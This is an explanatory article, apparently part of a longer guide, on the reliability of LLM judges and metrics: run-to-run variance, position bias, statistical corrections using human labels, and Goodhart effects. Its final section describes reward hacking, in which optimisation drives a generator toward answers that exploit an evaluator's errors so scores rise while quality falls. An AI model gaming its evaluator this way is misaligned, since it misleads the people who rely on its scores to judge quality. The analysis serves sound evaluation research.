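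## What does determinism add, and what does it hide?

A deterministic evaluator gives the same text the same score every time. BLEU is deterministic, and so is COMET if the software around it stays the same. LLM judges normally aren't, so their verdicts can change between two runs on identical answers. Determinism makes comparisons easier to check and often more precise, but a repeatable score can still be wrong.

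### What a repeatable score makes possible

Determinism's simplest benefit is that anyone can check a published result. A researcher who runs the same evaluator on the same texts should get exactly the same scores, so any discrepancy points to a mistake or a difference in set-up.

A deterministic evaluator also makes changes in a score easier to explain. Suppose a chatbot's answers score 71 and a new version's answers score 73. If the evaluator is deterministic, the difference must come from the answers, whereas an unstable judge might have given the old answers 73 on a second run. The rise still doesn't prove that the new version is better, because the chatbot may write different answers each time, but the developer can rule out randomness in the evaluator as the cause.

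The third benefit appears when two generators answer the same questions and a developer compares them question by question. Here are some made-up scores out of 10:

| Question | Generator A | Generator B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 1 |

A leads by one point. The standard error measures how much that lead would typically vary with another sample of questions. Most of the spread in the scores exists because question 1 is easy for both generators and question 4 is hard for both. Subtracting one generator's score from the other's on each question removes this shared spread. The differences have a variance of only 0.67, so the standard error is √(0.67 / 4) = 0.41. If the two columns came from unrelated sets of questions, their variances of 6.67 and 10 would add, and the standard error would be √((6.67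 + 10) / 4) = 2.04, twice the lead. An unpaired comparison would need 25 times as many questions to be as precise.

Pairing also works with an unstable evaluator, but the evaluator's random variation adds noise to the differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each and found that repeated scores for an answer typically varied by about 0.6 points out of 10. Noise of that size in every score would raise the standard error in the example from 0.41 to 0.59. A deterministic evaluator avoids this increase, but the standard error remains 0.41 because of the choice of questions.

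### Why an LLM judge can change its verdict

The main reason is sampling. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a judge gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%, it will answer "B" in about 40% of runs at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding), which here is "A".

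In practice, setting the temperature to 0 isn't enough to make a model's output deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

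The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, at least for ordinary text generation, because running the same batch again gives identical results.

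These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But once one token changes, all the later text can change too. A judge that writes a long explanation before its verdict encounters many such near-ties, so these differences probably affect it more than a judge that returns only a score.

Engineers can remove the effect by keeping the order of the calculations the same for every batch size. With that change, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The method is slower, though. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method. People who run a judge on their own machines can use it, but users of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers.

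### How often verdicts change

*Rating Roulette* measured how consistently three open models judged the same items over three runs with sampling on. On MT-Bench, even the most stable model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. Its alpha between runs was 0.563, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 0.265. Their alphas were higher when they checked summaries for factual consistency, at 0.788 and 0.326 respectively.

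At temperature 0, Norman and colleagues found much higher test-retest reliability, meaning a judge's agreement with itself when it scores the same items again. The alphas for 17 judges on MT-Bench ranged from 0.888 to 0.992, with an average of 0.944. The average fell to 0.913 on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. The two studies used mostly different models, so sampling may not explain the whole difference in reliability.

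Yagubyan ran many more repeats on far fewer items. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict on that question. The rate was 2.9% on the 14 more stable questions and 23.6% on the other 15. At temperature 0, the average rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of these changes may come from the order, and numerical effects may not explain all the changes that remained at temperature 0.

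To find out how many repeats a judge needs, Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 runs and checked how often their majority verdict matched that of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took three runs on average, and reaching 95% took 11. On the less stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were too few for 95%. Running every comparison 11 times would therefore be more than the stable questions need and too few for the rest. Yagubyan suggests running each comparison 5 to 10 times, then using 20 to 50 runs for those that remain uncertain.

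These rates probably overstate the instability of ordinary comparisons, because both answers in each pair were good by design. Yagubyan counts every departure from the judge's majority verdict as an error, which would mean about 14 errors in a benchmark of 100 questions. But the majority verdict is only the one the judge gives most often, and when it is wrong, the departures from it are correct.

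### One verdict, a majority vote or an average

A judge's token probabilities contain more information than its most likely verdict. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5. It gives the first answer a 55% probability of scoring 4 and a 45% probability of scoring 5. It gives the second a 55% probability of scoring 4 and a 45% probability of scoring 3. Greedy decoding scores both answers 4, and so does a majority vote over enough runs. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 4.45 and 3.55. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by taking only the most likely score as a major reason judges' scores contradict their direct comparisons.

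When a judge's probabilities aren't available, a developer can approximate its average score by sampling several scores. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared ways to combine five sampled scores. The table shows how each method's scores correlated with human scores when the judges had both a rubric and a reference answer.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
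|---|---|---|
| One greedy score | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Most common of five scores | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Average of five scores | 0.666 | 0.641 |

The average also ranked first in all ten other combinations of judge and prompt that Yamauchi and colleagues tested. The gains are modest but require no human labels.

*Rating Roulette* finds a similar benefit from majority votes. On the summaries, a vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a typical single run. Switching sampling off lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this setting hurts performance. The drops are weak evidence for that conclusion because they are no larger than the normal variation between runs. The benefit of voting seems to come from combining several verdicts, which can also be obtained without randomness.

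If a judge's probabilities are available, averaging over them can give a similar benefit without sampling. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the probability-weighted average was more accurate than the greedy verdict in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers separately and without an explanation, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Almost all of the gain came from breaking ties. The greedy scores tied on 17% of the pairs, which counted as half right, and the averages picked the better answer in 72% of those.

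An averaged score is also less sensitive to rounding. If the probabilities of a 4 and a 5 change from 50.1% and 49.9% to 49.9% and 50.1%, the greedy score rises by a whole point, but the average rises by only 0.002.

Written explanations reduce the advantage of using the whole score distribution. A judge that explains itself first tends to put nearly all the probability on one score, because it has committed to one line of argument. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the explanation improved averaged scores in 30 of 40 cases, although small models often needed one when they only had to name the better answer. The judges in these experiments are old, but *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat single decoded scores. Most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not offer token probabilities, so for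 many commercial judges the distribution can only be estimated by repeated sampling.

### When the evaluator itself changes

Repeating a judgment several times in one afternoon doesn't show whether the evaluator will give the same score next year. Providers can update a model without changing its name, and users may notice only when texts they have scored before get different scores.

This happened with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a comment is. Researchers have used it for years to test language models. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts without changing the texts, as they report in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In the version published in 2020, 21,744 of the prompts counted as toxic. After rescoring, only 11,676 did, a drop of 46% (the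 paper gives 49%).

The updates also affected comparisons. HELM, a benchmark that covered 37 language models at the time, scored each model's answers when the model joined and kept the result. It had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the answers together. On the main toxicity measure, 13 models got a different score and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. The published score of a recent method for making models less toxic fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring, so a new method that was no better could have looked almost ten points better if it was scored in 2023 and compared with the published figure.

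The newer version of Perspective may have been more accurate, but nobody could compare its scores with the old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore old outputs whenever they compare them with new ones. For growing benchmarks, they recommend rescoring a fixed control set of texts each time researchers add a model. If the control scores change, the outputs of every earlier model need rescoring.

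None of this works once an evaluator is no longer available. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service until 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to a replacement. After that, Perspective will no longer be able to score text, as is already the case with the original GPT-judge.

Keeping a copy of the model avoids that problem, but scores still depend on the software that runs it. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored the same translations with the same trained COMET model under two versions of its software. Between the older version and the newer one, the English–German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837 and the English–Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. A researcher with an outdated version of Python would have received the older software automatically.

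Reducing COMET's calculations to 8-bit precision did more damage. For English–German, the average score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, while the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as people did fell from 88.5% to 38.5%, worse than guessing. Batch size and the type of processor had mostly negligible effects, which is plausible because COMET returns a single number, so a rounding difference can't spread through a written answer. Zouhar and colleagues released a tool that prints a short signature of the software and model used, to make versions easier to report.

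For an LLM judge, the prompt and settings are part of the evaluator too. When Yagubyan compared two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem outside text evaluation, in a test of models' beliefs about hidden information in games. Rebuilding the test and running it on the same named model in the same period shifted the result by about as much as the effect under study. A model's name and a date are therefore not enough to repeat a measurement.

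### When the repeated verdict is wrong

A judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still be influenced by something irrelevant. The clearest example in *Reliability without Validity* is position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the share of wins for position A was from one half. These are five of their judges on MT-Bench:

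| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

Qwen 3 8B had both the highest test-retest reliability and the largest position bias. A team that tested judges only for repeatability would have chosen it. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen when the order changed, but its changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both repeatable and fairly balanced, so a reliable judge doesn't have to be a biased one.

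The last two columns are not quite consistent. If 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts changed with the order and every change favored the same position, that position would win 59.5% of the time, a bias of 0.095. A bias of 0.192 would require changes in about 38% of the pairs, unless the judge declared an implausible number of ties. Norman and colleagues may have measured bias on a different scale from the one they describe. Even at 18.9%, nearly one in five verdicts depended on the order.

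Difficult questions can make this worse. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts when the order changed on MT-Bench and 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. A judge that can't tell which solution is correct may have little basis for choosing besides the order. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were much better at recognising correct answers, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench.

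Yagubyan's evidence for position bias is also doubtful. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, answer "A" won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. But the order was shuffled between runs, and on half of the questions at least 96% of the verdicts were the same. That makes more sense if "A" refers to a particular answer than if it refers to whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, so the result could equally reflect a preference for its own text.

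The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did. If the judge's probabilities are available, a developer can average them instead of comparing the two verdicts. Suppose a judge picks answer X with a probability of 80% when X comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 55%, a slight preference for X, whereas comparing the verdicts would probably have given a tie. Both methods double the number of judgments. Randomising the order needs only one judgment per comparison and prevents either generator from gaining an advantage on average, but individual verdicts still depend on the order used.

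Without one of these precautions, position bias easily becomes differential bias. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and a developer always puts the new version's answer first, a new version that is no better than the old one will appear to win clearly, and rerunning the test will give the same result.

Swapping the order can't correct errors unrelated to position. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open judges score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average scores of nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, and Llama's scores averaged 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Averaging the three scores could not have corrected these errors because the scores were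 nearly identical. The judges were old and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

Fully deterministic evaluators also repeat their mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET empty translations, which deserve a score of zero. It scored them between 0.335 and 0.392 on average, depending on the languages. Six of one system's 2,075 English–Chinese translations scored lower than an empty translation.

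Developers sometimes try to make an LLM judge repeatable by fixing its seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Apart from numerical effects, the judge then makes the same choices each time it sees the same text. Suppose it picks the worse answer in 30% of runs on one question. Ten runs with different seeds would probably show that the verdict is uncertain. With a fixed seed, all ten runs will give the same verdict, and nothing in the results will show if it is wrong.

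Fixing the evaluator's seed also helps less than it seems to when a developer compares two versions of a generator. The new version writes different text, and even a trivial rewording can flip a close verdict. The score then changes because the wording changed, even if the quality did not. Greedy decoding has the same weakness. To see how much a score depends on the seed or the wording, a developer can try several seeds or score several paraphrases of the same answers.

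## Can a few human labels correct the evaluator's score?

A few hundred human labels can remove the bias from a generator's average score if they come from a random sample of that generator's answers. How much labelling this saves depends on how well the evaluator agrees with people on individual answers, and the saving is often modest.

An evaluator that agrees closely with people can still need correction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that an evaluator that agrees with people 90% of the time can still score one generator 10 points too high and another 10 points too low. That level of agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when the generators' true scores are more than 20 points apart.

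### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the pass-rate formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the usual name for the hit rate. Specificity is the share of bad answers that the evaluator rejects, or 1 minus the false-pass rate. In the earlier example, System A had an observed pass rate of 61%, and the evaluator had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The formula gives 0.51 / 0.85 = 60%, which is A's true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

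In practice, a developer has to estimate the two rates from human labels. Suppose the evaluator scores 10,000 of A's answers and passes 61%. People label another 200 random answers from A and find 120 good and 80 bad. The evaluator passes 114 of the good ones (95%) and 8 of the bad ones (10%). If these rates were exact, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 60% ± 1.1 points. But with another 80 bad answers, the evaluator might easily have passed 5 or 11. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes this uncertainty:

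variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here p is the pass rate over n answers and t is the estimated true rate. The specificity s₀ is estimated from m₀ bad answers and the sensitivity s₁ from m₁ good ones. In the example, the interval widens to ± 4.3 points. Even an unlimited number of evaluator scores would only narrow it to ± 4.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

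The correction is imprecise with a poor evaluator because the denominator is small. With the earlier example's sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.60, the interval is ± 22 points, compared with ± 6.8 from the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited evaluator scores. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

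Lee and colleagues' intervals are wide, but in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, they contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

### Error rates from another generator

A developer can use fewer human labels by measuring the evaluator's error rates once and reusing them for every generator. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if one generator gives more good answers than another, as long as the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both.

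When the evaluator's error rates differ between systems, the correction can make a comparison worse. In the earlier example, the evaluator was more lenient with system B's bad answers than with A's, and B scored 63.5%. The formula returns B's true rate of 55% if it uses error rates measured on B, but 62.9% if it uses A's. In the second case, B's false lead over A grows from 2.5 points to 2.9.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much more extreme case on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

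| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction picked the wrong model and gave it a far larger lead than the raw scores did. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than chance.

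Fiedler recommends comparing these sums before sharing error rates between models, but the shared correction can still be wrong when the models pass this check. On the mathematics questions, the two models' sums did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Error rates can also vary within one generator's answers, for example if the evaluator judges long ones less accurately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate, and one version lets them differ between groups of answers.

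### Adding the average human correction

Another method avoids estimating the two error rates. It measures how far the evaluator's scores are from the human labels on average, then adds that difference to the evaluator's overall score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it as *Prediction-Powered Inference*:

estimate = evaluator's average over the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − evaluator's score) over the labelled answers

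The first average can also include the labelled answers, which makes little difference when there are few of them.

Suppose the evaluator passes 61% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 more, people pass 116 (58%) and the evaluator passes 120 (60%). People's pass rate is 2 points lower than the evaluator's, so the corrected estimate is 61% minus 2 points, or 59%. This is one point higher than the estimate from the human labels alone, because the evaluator's pass rate was one point lower on the labelled answers than on the others, which suggests that the labelled answers were slightly worse than usual.

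The method is unbiased because the evaluator's average error on a random sample is, on average, the same as its average error on all the answers. If it scores a generator 8 points too high, the human labels in the sample will on average be 8 points lower than its scores, and subtracting the measured difference cancels the error on average. A bad evaluator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The method also works with scores that aren't pass or fail.

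Whether the correction works depends on which answers people label. If an evaluator overrates long answers and people label only short ones, the correction won't account for that bias. Labels on another generator's answers can fail for the same reason. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the evaluator's scores must also be independent of the labels used to correct them. A developer who rewrites a judge's prompt until the judge matches 200 labels can't use the same labels to measure its error, because it will probably do worse on other answers.

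With a very poor evaluator, the basic method can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, w, that determines how much the evaluator's scores count:

estimate = human average over the labelled answers + w × (evaluator's average over the unlabelled answers − evaluator's average over the labelled answers)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the evaluator. The best weight can be calculated from the data. The table compares the methods for system A, with 10,000 evaluator scores and 200 human labels. It uses the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

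| Method | Good evaluator (93% correct) | Poor evaluator (66% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 6.8 points | ± 6.8 points |
| Error-rate correction | ± 4.3 | ± 22.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 3.8 | ± 8.1 |
| The same with the best weight | ± 3.6 | ± 6.5 |

The best weight is about 0.84 for the good evaluator and 0.29 for the poor one. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than the error-rate correction. A developer who has human labels for a random sample of every generator's outputs therefore has little reason to use the error-rate correction. The correction is still useful when the labels come from a set with a different share of good answers, but only if the evaluator's error rates are the same on that set as on the outputs being scored.

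On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the weighted method came within about a point of the true difference. On biology, with Mistral Large as judge, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8. The interval, 5.9 to 23.7, narrowly excluded the true value. The labelled questions may have favoured Gemma. With a judge this weak, the method relies mostly on the human labels, and the estimate with a second judge was almost the same, at 13.7 points.

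### How many labels this saves

The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation, r, between the evaluator's scores and the human labels for a single generator's answers. With unlimited evaluator scores and the best weight, the variance falls to 1 − r² of what the human labels alone would give. For the same precision, a developer therefore needs 51% as many labels if r is 0.7, 19% as many if it is 0.9, and 91% as many if it is 0.3.

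An evaluator that ranks systems well may therefore save very few labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked systems well in Han and Kim's study, although its kappa on single votes was only 0.30. If its correlation with the votes was about as low, using it would reduce the number of votes needed by about 9%.

The method also had disappointing results before LLM judges existed. In 2018, researchers used an essentially equivalent correction with older automatic metrics, and Dorner and colleagues put the improvement at only around 10%. Better evaluators save more human judgments, but a close comparison can still require thousands. Wei and Jia calculated a minimum of 10,000 judgments per system for a one-point difference, and a metric with a correlation of 0.7 with human judgments would lower that only to about 5,100.

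### When the judge is no better than the generator

The savings in human labels are especially limited for a new model that is better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the generator's answers are correct. In that case, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the labels, however many verdicts the judge gives.

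The theorem applies when the true labels and the judge's verdicts are each pass or fail, and people label a uniformly random sample. It covers only corrections that use the judge's verdicts without modelling how they depend on each question.

A better generator reduces the savings because its bad answers are rarer, which makes the evaluator's verdicts less informative. The good evaluator, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, has an r² of 0.73 for system A, whose true rate is 60%. If it judges a generator with a true rate of 95% and its error rates stay the same, it wrongly fails 4.75% of all answers and correctly fails 4.5%, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. Its overall agreement with people is 94.75%, just below the generator's true rate, and r² falls to 0.41.

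The raw scores of a weak judge can sometimes rank a more accurate generator below a less accurate one. Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right. Generator X gets the same 80 right and 10 more. It matches the judge on those 80 and on the 10 that both get wrong, so it scores 90. Generator Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it matches the judge on only 85. Y is more accurate than X but scores lower, because the judge marks it wrong on the 15 questions that Y gets right and the judge gets wrong.

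In experiments, Dorner and colleagues used the correlation between judges' verdicts and the true labels to calculate the largest possible reduction in the number of labels needed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, this reduction was more than half only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it was always less than half. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the reduction, but it stayed below half when the judge was weaker than the generator.

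Although the models are old, the theorem also applies to newer ones, as long as judging is about as hard as answering. A judge with a reference solution may recognise correct answers far more reliably than the generator can produce them, which would allow larger savings. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, for example, the limit on savings rises from half of the labels to three quarters.

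### Reporting the result

Many papers still report a judge's raw pass rate without an interval. Under Fiedler's checklist, researchers should state whether a score is raw or corrected, which correction they used, how many human labels it relied on, and whether each generator had its own labels or shared them with others. They should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each generator, with intervals.

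A report should also specify which sources of uncertainty its interval includes. It might include the choice of questions but leave out the choice of labelled answers or the variation between repeated runs of the judge. Fiedler calculates intervals with the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. When two generators answer the same questions, each resample should keep their answers to a question together to preserve the benefit of pairing.

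For system A, a complete report might read: "We estimate that 60% of answers are good (95% interval 56.4% to 63.6%), using 10,000 judge verdicts and 200 random human labels of A's answers." The interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling the answers but treats the human labels as correct, so it doesn't include errors that the raters share.

If the judge turns out to be poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction with the most favorable result.

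### Which verdicts to send to a person

A corrected average doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong. That matters when each verdict has consequences, such as deciding whether a customer sees an answer. A panel of judges can flag cases where its members disagree, but it misses the mistakes they share.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, present a risk score called SCUR that needs no human labels. It uses the probabilities that several judges give to answers A and B, and combines three warning signs:

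- The panel's overall preference is close to 50–50.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' verdicts would predict.
- The probabilities change when the answers swap places or the grading instructions change.

SCUR converts each sign into a percentile by comparing the item with a set of other unlabelled items. If the percentiles, as fractions, are u, c and s, the risk is

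risk = 1 − ∛[(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]

On one item, the panel voted 60% to 40% for the wrong answer, and the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.79. On another, all the judges agreed on the wrong answer, but the risk was 0.97 because their probabilities were unusually sensitive to the conditions.

Ba and colleagues tested whether the panel made fewer mistakes on the items with the lowest risk. The table compares SCUR with a simpler method that uses only how close the panel's average probability is to 50–50.

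| Benchmark | Errors in all panel verdicts | Errors in the safest half, simple method | Errors in the safest half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |

SCUR did better on every benchmark, but on the three large ones the simple method achieved most of the improvement. The other two, LLMBar and LLMEval², had only 83 and 40 test items, so their results are much less certain. SCUR was also the best of the five methods tested at finding errors where at least 80% of the judges agreed.

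The score ranks verdicts by risk but doesn't give the probability that a verdict is wrong. On Chatbot Arena, nearly one in five of the "safest" verdicts contradicted the human vote, although some of those votes may reflect unusual taste. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when judges share a bias. The method requires token probabilities, and its full version also requires repeated judgments under different conditions.

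Labels from flagged items can't simply replace a random sample when a developer corrects the judge's average score. Suppose a judge passes 680 of 1,000 answers, and people review its 200 riskiest verdicts. The judge passed 120 of these answers, but people pass only 90. The judge passed 560 of the other 800. In a random sample of 100 of those, the judge passed 70 and people pass 67, so about 67% of the 800, or 536 answers, should be good. Adding the 90 gives an estimated pass rate of 62.6% for all 1,000. If the developer treated all 300 labels as one random sample, they would lower the judge's 68% pass rate by 11 points, to 57%, because the risky verdicts would count far too much.

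Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain on uncertain items can bias comparisons between generators if it abstains more often on one generator's good or bad answers than on another's.

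## Why can a score keep rising while quality falls?

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and optimisation selects for both. A harder search finds rarer answers, on which the evaluator has been tested less. Suppose a developer has checked an evaluator against human judgements on 500 ordinary answers. Only five of those are in the top-scoring 1%, where the winner of a best-of-100 search usually falls. Reinforcement learning can go much further and produce answers that the original generator would almost never have written. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong optimisation pushes a generator towards kinds of answers that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality start to dominate the score.

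The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in the context of monetary policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Depending on the evaluator's errors, quality may rise more slowly than the score or end up lower than before the optimisation began.

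### Ordinary errors cause a shortfall

Suppose an evaluator's score is an answer's quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. Across the generator's answers, the score has a correlation of 0.7 with quality. A developer draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The average gain in score is about 2.5 standard deviations, because the highest of 100 normal draws is on average that far above the mean. The gain in quality is 0.7 times as large, or about 1.8 standard deviations. If the developer could have selected on quality directly, the gain in quality would have been about 2.5 standard deviations.

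Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula behind this:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

Suppose a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, and the highest-scoring of several answers is chosen. On average, quality accounts for a fraction V_q/(V_q + V_e) of the winner's lead in score, where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the error. If the score's correlation with quality is 0.7, the fraction is 0.49, so slightly more than half of the lead is error. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher score still predicts higher quality. Choosing from 1,000 answers would raise expected quality 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and choosing from 10,000 would raise it 2.7. Imperfect agreement with people therefore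 makes optimisation less effective, but it can't by itself make quality fall.

### Rare, enormous errors

The same evaluator could also have a fault that makes it overrate something found in one answer in 1,000, by so much that the answer beats every normal one. The size of this error would vary enormously, and good and bad answers would be equally likely to trigger it.

| Answers drawn | Chance that at least one triggers the fault | Gain in quality without the fault | Gain in quality with the fault |
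|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.27 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.70 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 draws, an answer that triggers the fault almost always wins, and such answers are on average no better than one picked at random. The whole gain in quality is therefore lost, even though the score is higher than ever. A check on 500 random answers would have missed the fault about 61% of the time.

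A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a score's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the generator's ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, average quality keeps rising for as long as better answers exist.

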